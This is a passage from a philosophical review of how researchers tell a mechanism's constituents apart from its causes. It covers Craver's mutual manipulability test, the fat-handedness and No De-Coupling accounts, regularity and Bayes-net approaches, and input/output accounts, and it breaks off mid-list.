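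As Baumgartner and Gebharter set out the revision, *I* must still set the value of *X* and override its usual causes. The other conditions have exemptions:

- any route from *I* to *Y* goes through *X*, or through a variable related to *X* by supervenience;
- *I* is independent of every other cause of *Y*, apart from causes that lie on such a route.

*X* causes *Y* if an intervention of this kind on *X* changes *Y* while the other variables stay fixed. Variables on the path from *X* to *Y*, or related to either by supervenience, need not stay fixed. Woodward only sketched the exemption for supervenience, and Baumgartner and Gebharter supplied the full wording.

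The touch now counts as an ideal intervention on the folding. It affects the ions by a route that doesn't go through the folding, but the exemption covers the ions because they are part of what the folding supervenes on. Both CR1 and CR2 can therefore be met. But the new definition of a cause then implies that the folding and the release of ions cause each other, which is another contradiction if constitution is not causation.

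Krickel raised a more practical difficulty. To know that the exemption covers the ions, a researcher must already know that they help make up the folding, which is what she was trying to find out. So Woodward's reply to the charge of circularity, that a researcher need not know the answer in advance, cannot be used here. A researcher who wondered whether glia help make up some conscious state would have to settle that question before she could tell whether her experiment properly tested it.

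Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, goes further in defending the exemption. He argues that an intervention on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes whatever realises it, and that we should not treat the realiser as a confounder, meaning a rival cause that could mislead the experimenter. This fits Piccinini's picture of a single push better than the fork. However, Woodward is concerned with whether higher-level variables have effects, not with which parts belong to a mechanism. His condition of independent fixability might also remove the contradiction, because the folding and its cells, taken together, are not distinct enough for causation. But that would leave open what a successful top-down experiment establishes, if not a cause.

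Baumgartner and Gebharter removed the contradiction by adding a requirement about time: *X* causes *Y* only if, under some possible intervention on *X*, *X* changes before *Y* does, though *X* need not always change first. They hold that the folding and the changes in the cells always overlap in time, so neither causes the other. The touch still counts as an intervention under Woodward's exemption. CR2 can therefore be met without making constitution a kind of causation. They recommend this definition for work on mechanisms but do not claim that it suits every context.

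The definition works only if the phenomenon lasts as long as the whole process. If "folding" means the visible movement of the leaf, the cells may begin releasing ions before the movement starts, and the release could count as a cause of the folding rather than a constituent. ALML also fires before the worm's muscles contract, so whether its firing is part of the retreat or a cause of it depends on when the retreat begins. A researcher has to decide when the phenomenon begins before she can apply the definition.

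Krickel's own solution instead allows a form of interlevel causation in which the phenomenon and its components change at different times. She says this works for a car's engine and the car's motion, but perhaps not for the turning of its wheels, which happens at the same time as the motion.

The temporal requirement makes Craver's test consistent but weakens the evidence the test can provide. It makes every intervention the test calls for a common cause of the whole and the part, and a common cause makes its effects occur together even if they are not otherwise connected, as with the barometer and the storm. If a touch changes both the ions and the folding, the release of ions may be a constituent of the folding, or the touch may have two separate effects. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the results of Craver's experiments fit both possibilities equally well. They propose choosing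 between the two by asking why nobody ever finds a way to fold the leaf without changing any of its cells.

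## Using unavoidable joint changes as evidence

On a purely causal account of the mimosa, the release of ions and the folding are just two effects of the touch, while on a constitutive account the release is also part of the folding. Both accounts predict the same joint changes, so Baumgartner and Gebharter look beyond Craver's test for evidence that could decide between them.

A good enough experiment can usually decide between rival causal accounts that fit the same data. Baumgartner and Casini (2017) explain why in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. A cause and its effect are separate, and influence takes time to pass between them, so an experimenter can act on the cause alone or block the effect after the cause has happened. The experimenter can't do either with a whole and the parts that make it up. Tighter controls would not help, because the manipulation itself makes the result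 ambiguous between rival accounts. They infer that no experiment could be decisive about constitution, even in an ideal laboratory.

They assume that the folding is not identical to the changes in the cells. Someone who thinks it is identical would say that the touch has one effect, which people describe in two ways. But that person would still have to find out which changes in the cells the folding is identical to, and could not learn this from a joint change after a single touch either.

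### Why nobody finds a clean cause

Suppose one cause of the leaf's folding also changes the ions, another also changes the pressure, and every other cause that anyone tries changes the ions, the pressure or the tissue. The causal account fits each of these results, but it doesn't explain why nobody has found a way to fold the leaf while leaving all three alone, which should be possible if the folding is a separate effect. On the constitutive account, nobody has found a way because the folding consists of those changes, so it can't happen while all three stay the same.

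Baumgartner and Gebharter call this second-order evidence, because it concerns which kinds of cause turn up and not just what each one does. Accepting a hypothesis because it best explains the evidence is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Their *fat-handedness criterion* states what needs explaining:

A set {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} and Ψ meet the criterion if and only if every intervention on Ψ is a common cause of Ψ and at least one member of the set.

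They count the members of a set as constituents if those members meet this criterion and also pass Craver's test. Different interventions may change different members, so the criterion ties the phenomenon to the set as a whole and not to each part.

The strength of the inference depends on how hard people have looked for exceptions. Even if a hundred kinds of touch all release ions, some quite different treatment might still fold the leaf without releasing any. Baumgartner and Casini therefore ask researchers to vary both the manipulations and the conditions as much as possible.

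The criterion also counts some things as components that aren't. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, imagines somebody stopping a moving car with a huge hammer and smashing its windshield. The blow causes both the stop and the broken windshield, but the windshield is not part of what makes the car go. If the engine, transmission and wheels meet the criterion as a set, they still meet it after we add the windshield, just as a table's solidity still supervenes on its atoms after we add the colour of the carpet. Krickel objects that Baumgartner and Gebharter cannot distinguish the windshield from a real component.

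### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory deals with the windshield by requiring that the set contain nothing it could do without. They call it the No De-Coupling theory. In a 2025 paper that also attacks the 2021 successor to Craver's test, Baumgartner and Casini state it as four conditions. A part's activity Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if, and only if, some set of variables **V** contains Ψ and a smaller set **Φ** = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} such that:

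- *Parthood*: whatever the members of **Φ** do takes place within the region of space and time that Ψ occupies;
- *Coupling*: anything in **V** that causes a change in Ψ also causes, by a separate path, a change in some member of **Φ**;
- *Minimality*: no member could be removed from **Φ** without breaking the coupling;
- *No De-Coupling*: the coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to **V**.

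The windshield fails minimality. The hammer blow that broke it and stopped the car must also have changed the engine, the transmission or the wheels, so the set stays coupled to the car's movement without the windshield. Baumgartner and Casini treat a car's ashtray in the same way, since an accident can bend the ashtray and stop the car. The air conditioning also fails minimality because it starts and stops with the engine, which is already in the set.

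Craver defined constituents by experiments that are possible, whereas the No De-Coupling theory defines them by experiments that are impossible. One successful experiment in each direction is therefore enough to show that something is a constituent under Craver's test, but no number of experiments is enough under the No De-Coupling theory, because the next one might reveal a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of the supposed constituents.

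### Two populations of neurons and their blood supply

Suppose Ψ is the total firing of two populations of neurons, Φ₁ is the firing of the first population and Φ₂ is the firing of the second, so that Ψ = Φ₁ + Φ₂. Let Φ₃ be the blood flow in the same patch of tissue, which normally rises when the neurons fire more. The blood vessels run between the neurons, so we can grant that Φ₃ meets the parthood condition. An experimenter has four ways to raise the total, two of which include a drug that stops the vessels from widening. In arbitrary units, the results might be:

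| Cause | Φ₁ | Φ₂ | Ψ | Φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| A: stimulate the first population | 50 | 60 | 110 | 55 |
| B: stimulate the second population | 40 | 70 | 110 | 55 |
| C: as A, with the drug | 50 | 60 | 110 | 50 |
| D: as B, with the drug | 40 | 70 | 110 | 50 |

The set {Φ₁, Φ₂} passes the test. A sum cannot change unless one of the numbers in it changes, so no further cause could change the total without changing Φ₁ or Φ₂. Neither population is redundant, because A changes the total without changing Φ₂, and B changes it without changing Φ₁. A stimulus that raised Φ₁ by 10 and lowered Φ₂ by 10 would leave the total at 100, but the theory allows parts to change without changing the whole.

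A researcher who knows only about A and B cannot exclude blood flow. The set {Φ₃} also passes, because both causes change the flow and a set with one member has no redundant member. C rules out {Φ₃} by raising the total while the flow stays at 50. But {Φ₁, Φ₃} still passes, because A and C change Φ₁, B changes Φ₃, and neither member is redundant. To rule out that set, the researcher also needs D, which changes the total but neither Φ₁ nor Φ₃. C has already ruled out {Φ₂, Φ₃}. The set of all three is coupled to the total but is not minimal, since the two populations are enough without the blood flow, so blood flow is now excluded.

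Cutting off the blood supply altogether would not make blood flow count as a part again. The neurons would soon stop firing, so the change in the total would still come with a change in Φ₁ or Φ₂. This is an advantage over Craver's test, which blood flow in general seemed to pass in both directions unless we had already decided to call it a background condition.

In the example, the coupling is certain because Ψ is defined as a sum. Researchers can't define a conscious state that way, so they would have to infer the coupling from failed attempts to break it. They would also need a way, independent of the neurons in question, to tell whether the conscious state had changed.

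The populations also work side by side, whereas the parts of many mechanisms form a chain. In the mimosa, the release of ions lowers the pressure, which makes the tissue collapse, so anything that folds the leaf by releasing ions also changes the tissue. If nothing can fold the leaf without collapsing the tissue, then the collapse by itself is coupled to the folding, and minimality seems to exclude the ions and the pressure. A defender could describe the phenomenon more broadly, as the whole process that begins with the release, so that a folding that stalled halfway would also count as a change in Ψ. The ions may then count as constituents, but what counts as a constituent would depend on how the phenomenon is described.

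The theory gives definite answers about two cases that were awkward for Craver's test, a person's kidneys and the bottom bracket of a bicycle. According to Baumgartner and Casini, each kidney is a constituent because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. They say the bracket is not a constituent because it stays as it is whether or not the bicycle moves, so the bracket and the bicycle's movement have no common causes. That reason seems wrong, since removing the bracket changes both. Minimality is a better reason to exclude the bracket, because removing it also upsets the turning of the spindle, so a set that already includes the spindle doesn't need the bracket.

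### How much searching is enough

One clean cause of Ψ, meaning a cause that changes no member of the set, refutes a coupling. It does not show that any particular member is irrelevant, because that member may belong to another set (as blood flow did after C). Baumgartner and Casini accept that every verdict to include or exclude a part is therefore inductive. They offer no general rule for when to stop searching, which they think depends on the number of variables the researchers started with, the type of mechanism and how much the researchers already know about it.

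Krickel doubts that scientists really reason this way, which case studies can address. Her other objection is harder to answer. She asks why anyone should believe in constitution as an extra relation if a purely causal account fits the result of every experiment. Baumgartner and Casini reply that only constitution explains why the coupling never breaks, but they concede that the evidence does not require this conclusion and that the inference rests on pragmatic considerations about explanatory power. Someone who cares more about having few kinds of relation than about explaining why searches for a break in the coupling have failed could reasonably decline to draw that conclusion.

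The lack of certainty is a weaker objection. The claim that one thing does not cause another has the same logical form, since it means that no possible intervention on the first would change the second. Researchers who conclude that a drug has no effect on a disease also generalise from a limited number of trials, and few people think this makes their conclusion worthless.

### Interventions that are clean among the parts

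Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, try to get a firm verdict from a single experiment. They accept that any intervention on a phenomenon must also change its parts, but they point out that it need not be clumsy *among* the parts. They call an intervention on a part Φ *horizontally surgical* with respect to Ψ if:

- it causes a change in Φ;
- any changes it causes in Φ and Ψ happen at the same time;
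- it directly causes a change in at most one activity on each level below Ψ.

Their example is an amplifier with two transistors, whose total gain is roughly the sum of the two transistors' gains. The first transistor has a heat sink, a piece of metal that draws heat away. Applying a voltage increases the gain and warms the heat sink, but the heat sink warms only after the transistor starts working, so the second condition excludes it. A second heat sink has come loose and does nothing. A hammer blow could smash it and a transistor together, but the blow would directly change two activities on the same level, which the third condition forbids.

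If a horizontally surgical intervention on a part changes both the part and the phenomenon, then the part is a constituent. Baumgartner and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose somebody pricks a rat's hippocampus with a needle, and this changes both the map that the hippocampus is producing and the oxygen concentration in one of its blood vessels. Suppose also that the prick is horizontally surgical but the oxygen is not a constituent. The argument then runs as follows:

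1. The map and the oxygen change at the same time, because the prick is horizontally surgical.
2. Any change in the map consists of a simultaneous change in some constituent on every lower level. On the oxygen's level, that might be the firing of certain neurons.
3. The firing and the oxygen therefore change at the same time, so neither change causes the other.
4. The prick must have caused both changes directly. But it was supposed to cause only one directly on that level.

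So either the oxygen is a constituent or the prick was not horizontally surgical. The proof is valid, but it does not establish which. Baumgartner and colleagues choose the second because neuroscientists commonly take the map to consist of neural activity. That reason would beg the question in a dispute about whether oxygen is a constituent. To settle the dispute by experiment, a researcher would have to show that the needle directly changed nothing else on the same level, which requires a fairly complete list of the things on that level and a way to measure them all at once. Passing a current through brain tissue, for instance, is likely to affect neurons, glia and blood vessels together.

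This is compatible with Baumgartner and Casini's claim that a decisive experiment is impossible, because the later argument makes different assumptions. It assumes that every change in a phenomenon involves a constituent on every lower level, and that simultaneous changes never cause one another. Under these assumptions, ruling out every other activity on a level leaves only one candidate. The No De-Coupling theory does not use the assumption about simultaneous changes.

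Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, argues that biological mechanisms generally fail the third condition because they contain both chains of activities and parallel activities. Parallel activities are a problem in the worm, where a tap on the head pushes on ALML and ALMR together and so is not horizontally surgical with respect to either neuron. An experimenter might avoid this by stimulating one neuron alone. Kistler also objects that the account requires researchers to detect two or more activities simultaneously, which they do not usually do.

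Baumgartner and colleagues consider turning their condition into a full definition, so that a part would be a constituent *only* if a horizontally surgical intervention on it were possible. They leave this open because such an intervention may be impossible for some constituents. Without that requirement, the lack of such an intervention on blood or glia would not show that either lies outside a mechanism.

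### Heartbeats, spare parts and complex phenomena

Krickel also objects that accounts based on fat-handedness cannot separate components from background conditions. Craver excluded the heartbeat from the mechanism for word-stem completion because completing words does not change it. But if every intervention changes both levels at once, there are no separate top-down and bottom-up experiments, so the heartbeat cannot be excluded for failing the top-down one. Moreover, stopping the heart changes both the heartbeat and the person's performance, so it is a common cause of the two.

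Requiring the set to be minimal weakens this objection. Showing the person a different word stem can change the answer while the heart beats as before, so the heartbeat alone is not coupled to the task. When stopping the heart affects the task, it does so by changing what the neurons do, so a set that includes the right neurons doesn't need the heart. But this works only if researchers already have a fairly complete set of neurons. If some are missing, the heartbeat might stand in for them, as blood flow did when it was paired with one population.

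Another objection is that different arrangements of parts can produce the same phenomenon, which is called multiple realisation. A change in a constituent may therefore leave the phenomenon as it was. This is a problem for Romero's version of the criterion, which requires every intervention on a constituent to change the phenomenon too. The No De-Coupling theory does not require this.

Krickel also objects that these accounts represent a complicated phenomenon with a single variable. A neuron's spike rises, peaks and falls, and then the neuron briefly resists firing again. Different components matter at different stages, so we can learn that a channel is relevant to "the spike" without learning which stage it helps to explain. A researcher could answer by testing the rise, the peak and the fall as separate phenomena. This fits Glennan's Law, but the researcher would have to repeat an already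 open-ended search for each stage. A conscious experience may well have as many aspects as a spike, and researchers know much less about how to divide it up.

### Whether neuroscientists reason this way

Baumgartner and Casini (2017) did not test their theory against real research, but others have since tried to. Van Eck (2018), in *Constitutive relevance in cognitive science*, argues that the theory describes cognitive science better than Craver's test does. One of his cases is a study by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They looked back at the original far more often than memorising it would have required. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long.

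The philosopher David Kaplan had presented this as a success for Craver's test, since copying produces eye movements and preventing the movements slows the copying. Van Eck replies that Kaplan used only one experiment from a series, and reads the whole series as a test of whether eye movements and copying stay coupled under different manipulations. But people who kept their eyes still did finish copying. If Ψ is completing the copy, eye movements alone are not coupled to it and would have to belong to a larger set. If Ψ is the speed of copying, this result doesn't break the coupling.

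Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, make a similar case with research on long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that many researchers link to memory. Alcohol, one of their examples, both impairs memory and inhibits potentiation. But it also disrupts the brain in other ways that may explain the memory impairment, so the joint change is weak evidence that potentiation is part of the mechanism of memory.

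The evidence from more selective drugs is mixed. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats AP5, which blocks the NMDA receptor. Doses that prevented potentiation also seemed to stop the rats from learning to find the platform in the water maze. But in a 1995 study, rats that had already trained on a similar task in a different room learned the new task even though AP5 was blocking potentiation. Şerban and Holm read such studies as attempts to separate potentiation from learning, and think this explains why neuroscientists hesitate to call potentiation *the* mechanism of memory. They argue that, on Craver's test, one good experiment in each direction should have settled the question.

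The 1995 result fits the theory. Training changed what the rats knew without producing potentiation, so potentiation by itself is not coupled to that kind of learning, although it might belong to a larger set that is. But Craver's view also gives researchers a reason to keep experimenting, since he held that each kind of experiment makes up for weaknesses in the others. Şerban and Holm grant that his account can explain the demand for more experiments as a concern for robust results.

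Another of Şerban and Holm's examples fits the No De-Coupling theory less well. In some studies, electrical stimulation produced potentiation in animals that did not learn the task. Şerban and Holm suggest that this also breaks the coupling, but the theory's definition allows a part to change without the whole. Yet critics of the potentiation hypothesis do seem to count such results against it, since they complain that potentiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for storing memories. These results bear directly on Craver's bottom-up condition, which requires that changing the part changes the phenomenon, but they don't count as evidence under the No De-Coupling theory.

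## Finding constituents from regularities and probabilities

Critics who say that potentiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for memory are using terms that philosophers applied to causes long before Woodward defined causes by interventions. Some philosophers also define constituents in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. On their accounts, something is a constituent because of how its activity regularly occurs with the phenomenon, and experiments are only a way to discover that regularity. These accounts therefore don't require that anyone be able to intervene ideally on a whole.

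### Parts of something sufficient

The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the idea for causes. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit is not enough by itself, because the fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. All three together are enough, but the other two would not be enough without the short circuit. Short circuits aren't necessary for house fires, though, since a tipped lantern can also start one. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

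Couch applied this to mechanisms in 2011. He defined a relevant part as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, though not necessary, for what the whole does. Suppose a structure has parts A, B, C and D, and the first three, organised as they are, are enough for some capacity. If losing any one of these three would remove the capacity, then A, B and C are relevant and D is not. In the eye, the light receptors are relevant to telling colours apart, but waste floating in the fluid is not.

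Jens Harbecke had published a similar account in 2010. He wanted a complete list of the sufficient sets, so that the phenomenon occurs if and only if at least one of them does, and he required the activities in them to be parts of the phenomenon. With two sets of two activities, the result looks like this:

Ψ if and only if (Φ₁ and Φ₂) or (Φ₃ and Φ₄)

In a simplified worm, for example, Ψ could be the passage of a touch signal from the head to the motor neurons. Φ₁ would then be the firing of the ALML neuron, and Φ₂ the activity of a relay neuron that passes on ALML's signal. Φ₃ and Φ₄ would be the corresponding activities for ALMR, on the other side of the body. Either side is enough for the signal to reach the motor neurons, but each side needs both of its activities, so all four are constituents.

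If a researcher silences ALML in this worm, the signal still gets through on the other side. Craver's test had the same problem with a single kidney. The formula still counts ALML's firing as a constituent, because it depends only on whether Φ₂ would be enough without Φ₁. The two brackets could also describe two worms with different wiring, each with only one route. The formula is the same either way, so it covers both backup parts and multiple realisation but doesn't distinguish them.

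Couch instead takes the phenomenon to be the filtering that one kidney did on a particular occasion. That kidney was necessary for that filtering, even if the other could have taken over. This works, but only because it narrows the phenomenon. If we want to explain how the body kept its blood plasma steady while both kidneys were working, neither kidney was necessary even on that occasion. Harbecke's list of alternatives seems a better way to include them.

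Each bracket is a minimal sufficient set, which is also how neuroscientists define an NCC, so the same difficulty with background conditions arises. Oxygen is as much an INUS condition of the fire as the short circuit is. Couch writes about *parts*, and no collection of neurons is enough for thought without oxygen, so the oxygen inside the brain seems to qualify as well. It may not qualify if the sets contain activities instead. If the neurons are already firing, the oxygen has already helped make that happen, and adding it to the set is redundant. But this assumes that the firing is enough for the phenomenon, which someone who thinks that glia or blood contribute to consciousness would deny.

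### The data this would take

Four activities that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and the signal gets through in seven of them. To show that Φ₁ is not redundant, a researcher needs two cases that differ in Φ₁ and in no other activity. Only some pairs will do, as these four combinations show (1 means present and 0 absent):

| Φ₁ | Φ₂ | Φ₃ | Φ₄ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
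| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows show that Φ₁ matters, but the bottom two don't show this, because the other route is working. Φ₁ makes a difference in only three of the eight possible settings of the other three activities.

With 20 candidate activities there would be more than a million combinations, but software can compare them. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, present a script called mLCA that turns yes-or-no tables like this into models of mechanisms with several levels. But no script can supply combinations that never occurred. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ always occur together, a formula containing both fits the table as well as one containing either alone. Neurons' firing and the blood flow around them almost always occur together unless somebody separates them,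 so researchers will still need interventions to get the data. These don't have to be ideal interventions on the phenomenon as a whole, as long as they produce the missing row of the table.

Real data also contain exceptions. Strictly, a single case in which Φ₁ and Φ₂ occur without Ψ is enough to show that they aren't sufficient, and neurons aren't reliable enough to rule out such cases. Couch notes that his account takes from Mackie's the assumption that a full mechanism guarantees its phenomenon. An account based on probabilities could allow for some exceptions.

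### Constitution in a Bayes net

In 2017 Alexander Gebharter, Baumgartner's co-author on the argument about the mimosa, proposed looking for constituents with a method that computers already use to look for causes. The method relies on *causal Bayes nets*. A causal Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, never in a circle, together with the probabilities of all the variables' values. Its main assumption, the *Markov condition*, is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. To someone who knows the air pressure (A), for instance, a barometer's reading (B) is no further help in predicting a storm (S). The pressure *screens off* one from the other, and the probability of any combination of the three splits into simple factors:

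P(A, B, S) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(S | A)

This is the Markov factorisation. In general, each variable contributes one factor, its probability given its direct causes.

Gebharter observed that constituents screen things off too. Anyone who knows the state of every constituent knows the state of the phenomenon, so no other information can add to that. A complete set of constituents therefore behaves like direct causes that determine their effect, and an incomplete set behaves like direct causes that only change its probability. Casini and Baumgartner (2023), in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, explain how Gebharter concluded that the PC algorithm, a standard search program, could find causes and constituents together.

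PC starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It erases a line if the two variables are independent, either outright or once the values of some others are known. Afterwards it works out which way some of the remaining lines point. Suppose Φ₁ and Φ₂ each occur half the time, independently, and Ψ occurs exactly when both do. The search then goes as follows:

1. PC joins all three variables.
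2. Φ₂ occurs half the time whether or not Φ₁ does, so PC erases the line between them.
3. Ψ occurs in half the cases with Φ₁ and in none without it. Knowing Φ₂ does not remove the connection, since among cases with Φ₂, Ψ occurs whenever Φ₁ does and never otherwise. The line between Φ₁ and Ψ stays, and so does the one between Φ₂ and Ψ.
4. PC points both lines at Ψ, giving Φ₁ → Ψ ← Φ₂.

The last step is safe because Φ₁ and Φ₂ are independent at first and become dependent only when PC takes Ψ into account. In a case where Ψ is absent, for example, we can infer from the presence of Φ₂ that Φ₁ is missing. If Ψ had caused both, or had been a link in a chain between them, they would have been dependent until PC took Ψ into account.

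The researcher, not PC, labels each arrow as causal or constitutive by checking whether what happens at its tail takes place inside what happens at its head.

Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023), in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, prove that the method works in general for cases like this one. Their proof requires each constituent to be independent of some other constituent, either outright or given other measured variables, and assumes that every common cause has been measured. The proof doesn't cover the mimosa, because the changes in its cells form a chain.

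### When the parts fix the whole

PC's second main assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the arrows imply it. Gebharter saw that constitution can violate this assumption. Suppose the flow of ions determines which neurons spike, and the spikes determine the total firing in a region. Anyone who knows the ion flow can work out the total, so learning about the spikes adds no information about it. PC then removes the line between the spikes and the total, even though the total consists of those spikes.

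He restricted the variables to those for a phenomenon and its parts one level below, which rules out chains like the one from ions to total firing. He had also considered leaving out some constituents, so that the rest would no longer fix the whole. He decided against this because a missing constituent may also influence other variables, and PC would then find correlations that it could not explain correctly.

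Casini and Baumgartner argue that the restriction isn't enough. They return to the amplifier with two transistors, here working one after the other. The first transistor raises a 2-volt signal to 4 volts and the second raises it to 16, so their gains are 2 and 12 and the total gain is 14. Because the two gains determine the total, neither the input nor the distortion in the loudspeaker adds any information about the total once the two gains are given. PC therefore disconnects the total from both. In the resulting graph, the amplifier's overall gain has no causes outside the amplifier and no effects at all.

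Gebharter accepts this result. He holds that wholes have no detectable causes or effects of their own and that all the causation runs through their parts. But each transistor's gain can also be calculated by subtracting the other's gain from the total. If the total is 14 and the second gain is 12, the first must be 2. PC therefore disconnects both transistors from the input signal too, and the finished diagram contains no path between variables that are plainly correlated.

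Casini and Baumgartner also measured how often PC goes wrong, assuming that Gebharter's view of wholes is correct. They simulated 2,000 data sets from a slightly larger version of the amplifier, with 10,000 observations in each. In half the data sets the total gain was exactly the sum of the other two, and in the other half they added random noise to it. A quarter of the lines PC drew were false when the total was exact, compared with about 8% when it was noisy. With the exact total, PC identified the first transistor as a constituent in 76% of the data sets and the second in only 13.5%. A different statistical test was better at recognising the independence that exact sums create, but it made PC miss about half the true lines.

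Glymour and his co-authors reply to the amplifier example that researchers who define one variable as the sum of others know they have done so, and can tell the program not to use the total when it tests the other connections. That would restore the link between each transistor and the input. This is good advice for amplifiers, but nobody knows which variables determine a conscious state, and knowing that would nearly amount to knowing its constituents. Software can often help by detecting that some variables in a data set determine others, but it can't tell whether the former are constituents of the latter.

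Glymour and colleagues also deny that composition is deterministic. All sulfuric acid contains sulfur, but the presence of sulfur doesn't guarantee sulfuric acid, so one component does not determine the whole. That is true, but the objection concerns *complete* sets of constituents. They themselves say that when the components jointly determine a composite, whether PC finds the composite's effects is a matter of luck.

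Their most striking evidence comes from geology. In work for NASA published in 2002, researchers used a modified version of the PC algorithm to look for carbonate minerals in rocks by comparing the light the rocks reflected with a library of known minerals. Its results agreed with experts' judgments about whether carbonates were present for 15 of 20 samples from the Mojave desert. In another trial, a human specialist spent twelve hours on a collection of spectra and missed almost all of the carbonates except the two most common kinds. PC found many of the ones he had missed in a few minutes. These results did reveal what the rocks were made of, but carbonate is part of a rock whatever the rock is doing, whereas the hard question about a brain is which of its many parts contribute to a particular phenomenon.

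Glymour and colleagues don't recommend the method for minds. PC needs a value for the whole in every case, and psychologists have no direct measurements of mental states, only of behaviour and of physical signs such as brain scans.

### What still separates constitution from causation

Both approaches borrow a theory of causation and apply it to parts and wholes, so a critic may ask what makes the result a theory of constitution. Couch answers that a mechanism guarantees its phenomenon more strongly than a cause guarantees its effect, and does so at the same moment. These differences distinguish constitution from causation, but a table of regularities cannot show them. The table records that Ψ occurred whenever Φ₁ and Φ₂ did, and it would look the same if Φ₁ and Φ₂ had occurred a millisecond before Ψ and caused it.

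In practice, then, researchers have to use parthood to tell constitution from causation. Gebharter can say that he claims only that the two relations share a pattern of probabilities, not that they are the same relation. But location can't distinguish a blood vessel that helps to make up the phenomenon from one that only supplies the neurons, so researchers can't use it to decide how to read an arrow that PC draws from the vessel. Kistler finds a similar gap in two other recent proposals, including horizontally surgical interventions. Each supplies only part of what researchers need for a model that shows both causal and constitutive links.

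On Gebharter's account, wholes still differ sharply from their parts in one way, because the parts have detectable effects and the whole does not. Most mechanists reject this view, and it is especially awkward for consciousness. Researchers usually learn what people experience by asking them, and they assume that the experience affects the answer. On Gebharter's view, only the constituents of the experience would make a detectable difference to what people say.

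A later paper by Gebharter and Maria Sekatskaya explores avoiding this problem by replacing strict supervenience with a probabilistic version. If the parts no longer fix the whole with certainty, they need not screen it off from everything else, and mental states could have effects. The drawback is that the whole could sometimes differ even though its parts were the same.

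## Testing whether a part lies between input and output

The objection to intervening on a whole treats the phenomenon as one variable, Ψ, which always changes together with some of its parts. Several philosophers have responded by splitting the phenomenon into its beginning, or input (Ψin), and its end, or output (Ψout). When a mimosa leaf folds, for example, the input is a touch and the output is the closed leaf. The cells release their potassium ions after the touch and before the leaf has closed, so the release overlaps with neither. A researcher can then ask whether the touch makes the cells release ions and whether the release makes the leaf close, which are both ordinary causal questions.

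touch → ions → closed leaf

The last term here is the leaf's final state, not the folding process that includes the ion release, so no part has to cause its own whole. That is how this structure differs from one it resembles, touch → ions → folding, which Baumgartner and Gebharter ruled out. The approach also settles that touching the plant is an intervention on what triggers the folding, not on the folding itself, and the test requires only an intervention on the trigger.

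In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich adopt this approach and point out that Craver had already hinted at it in his 2007 book. He wrote there that each kind of experiment is meant to show that a part's activity is "causally between the inputs and outputs" of the phenomenon.

### Brakes and mice

The philosopher Totte Harinen worked out the idea first. *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014) uses a bicycle's brakes as an example. The input is force on the lever, and the output is the pads pressing on the rim. Squeezing the lever moves the cable, and moving the cable presses the pads to the rim, so the cable lies between the two. The speedometer doesn't lie between them, because although its reading falls whenever the rider brakes, switching it off doesn't affect the braking. A loose mudguard doesn't either, because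 although it can jam the brakes, squeezing the lever doesn't loosen it.

Harinen concludes that some relations between levels are causal. For example, the arrival of a signal at a neuron supervenes on chemicals binding to many receptors, so nobody can change the arrival without changing some of the receptors. Using Woodward's exemption for supervenience, he still counts changing the arrival as an ideal intervention. The arrival then causes a channel further along the cell to open. He places the arrival at the higher level and the channel's opening at the lower level.

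Prychitko later defended a similar account without accepting causation between levels. In a passage that Kistler quotes, Prychitko holds that a part is a component if the system's input causes the part's activity and that activity causes the system's output.

Krickel also divides the phenomenon up in time, but she keeps more of Craver's original test. Her example is a mouse looking for the hidden platform in Morris's water maze. The mouse's search has spatial parts, such as the activity of the hippocampus, and temporal parts, such as entering the water, turning left and reaching the platform. A spatial part and a temporal part can occur at different times, so one can cause the other. On her account, a part's activity Φ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if, and only if:

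- Φ is a spatial part of Ψ;
- some temporal part of Ψ causes Φ;
- some temporal part of Ψ is an effect of Φ.

If somebody had started the mouse at a different spot, the activity in its hippocampus would have been different a moment later. If somebody had then altered that activity, the mouse would have reached the platform at a different time, so the hippocampus passes the test. The stomach of an ordinary mouse fails both causal conditions. But Krickel imagines a mouse whose weak stomach growls whenever the mouse moves fast, and the growling affects how it moves. She accepts that the growling is a constituent of that mouse's movements, though not of the movements of mice in general.

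This test gives a definite answer after two successful interventions, but it counts many things as parts of the mechanism. Swimming speeds up a mouse's heart, and the faster heartbeat keeps the mouse swimming. The heart therefore passes as easily as the hippocampus, even in a mouse with normal anatomy.

An event at the very start of the phenomenon has no earlier temporal part to cause it, and an event at the very end has no later temporal part to affect. Krickel answers that researchers can divide the first and last stages more finely until they find an earlier or later part.

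### The 2021 test

Craver and colleagues replaced mutual manipulability with a test they call *matched interlevel experiments*. According to them, four results are together enough to establish that a part's activity Φ is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter brings about Ψin while preventing or inhibiting Φ, Ψout changes or does not occur;
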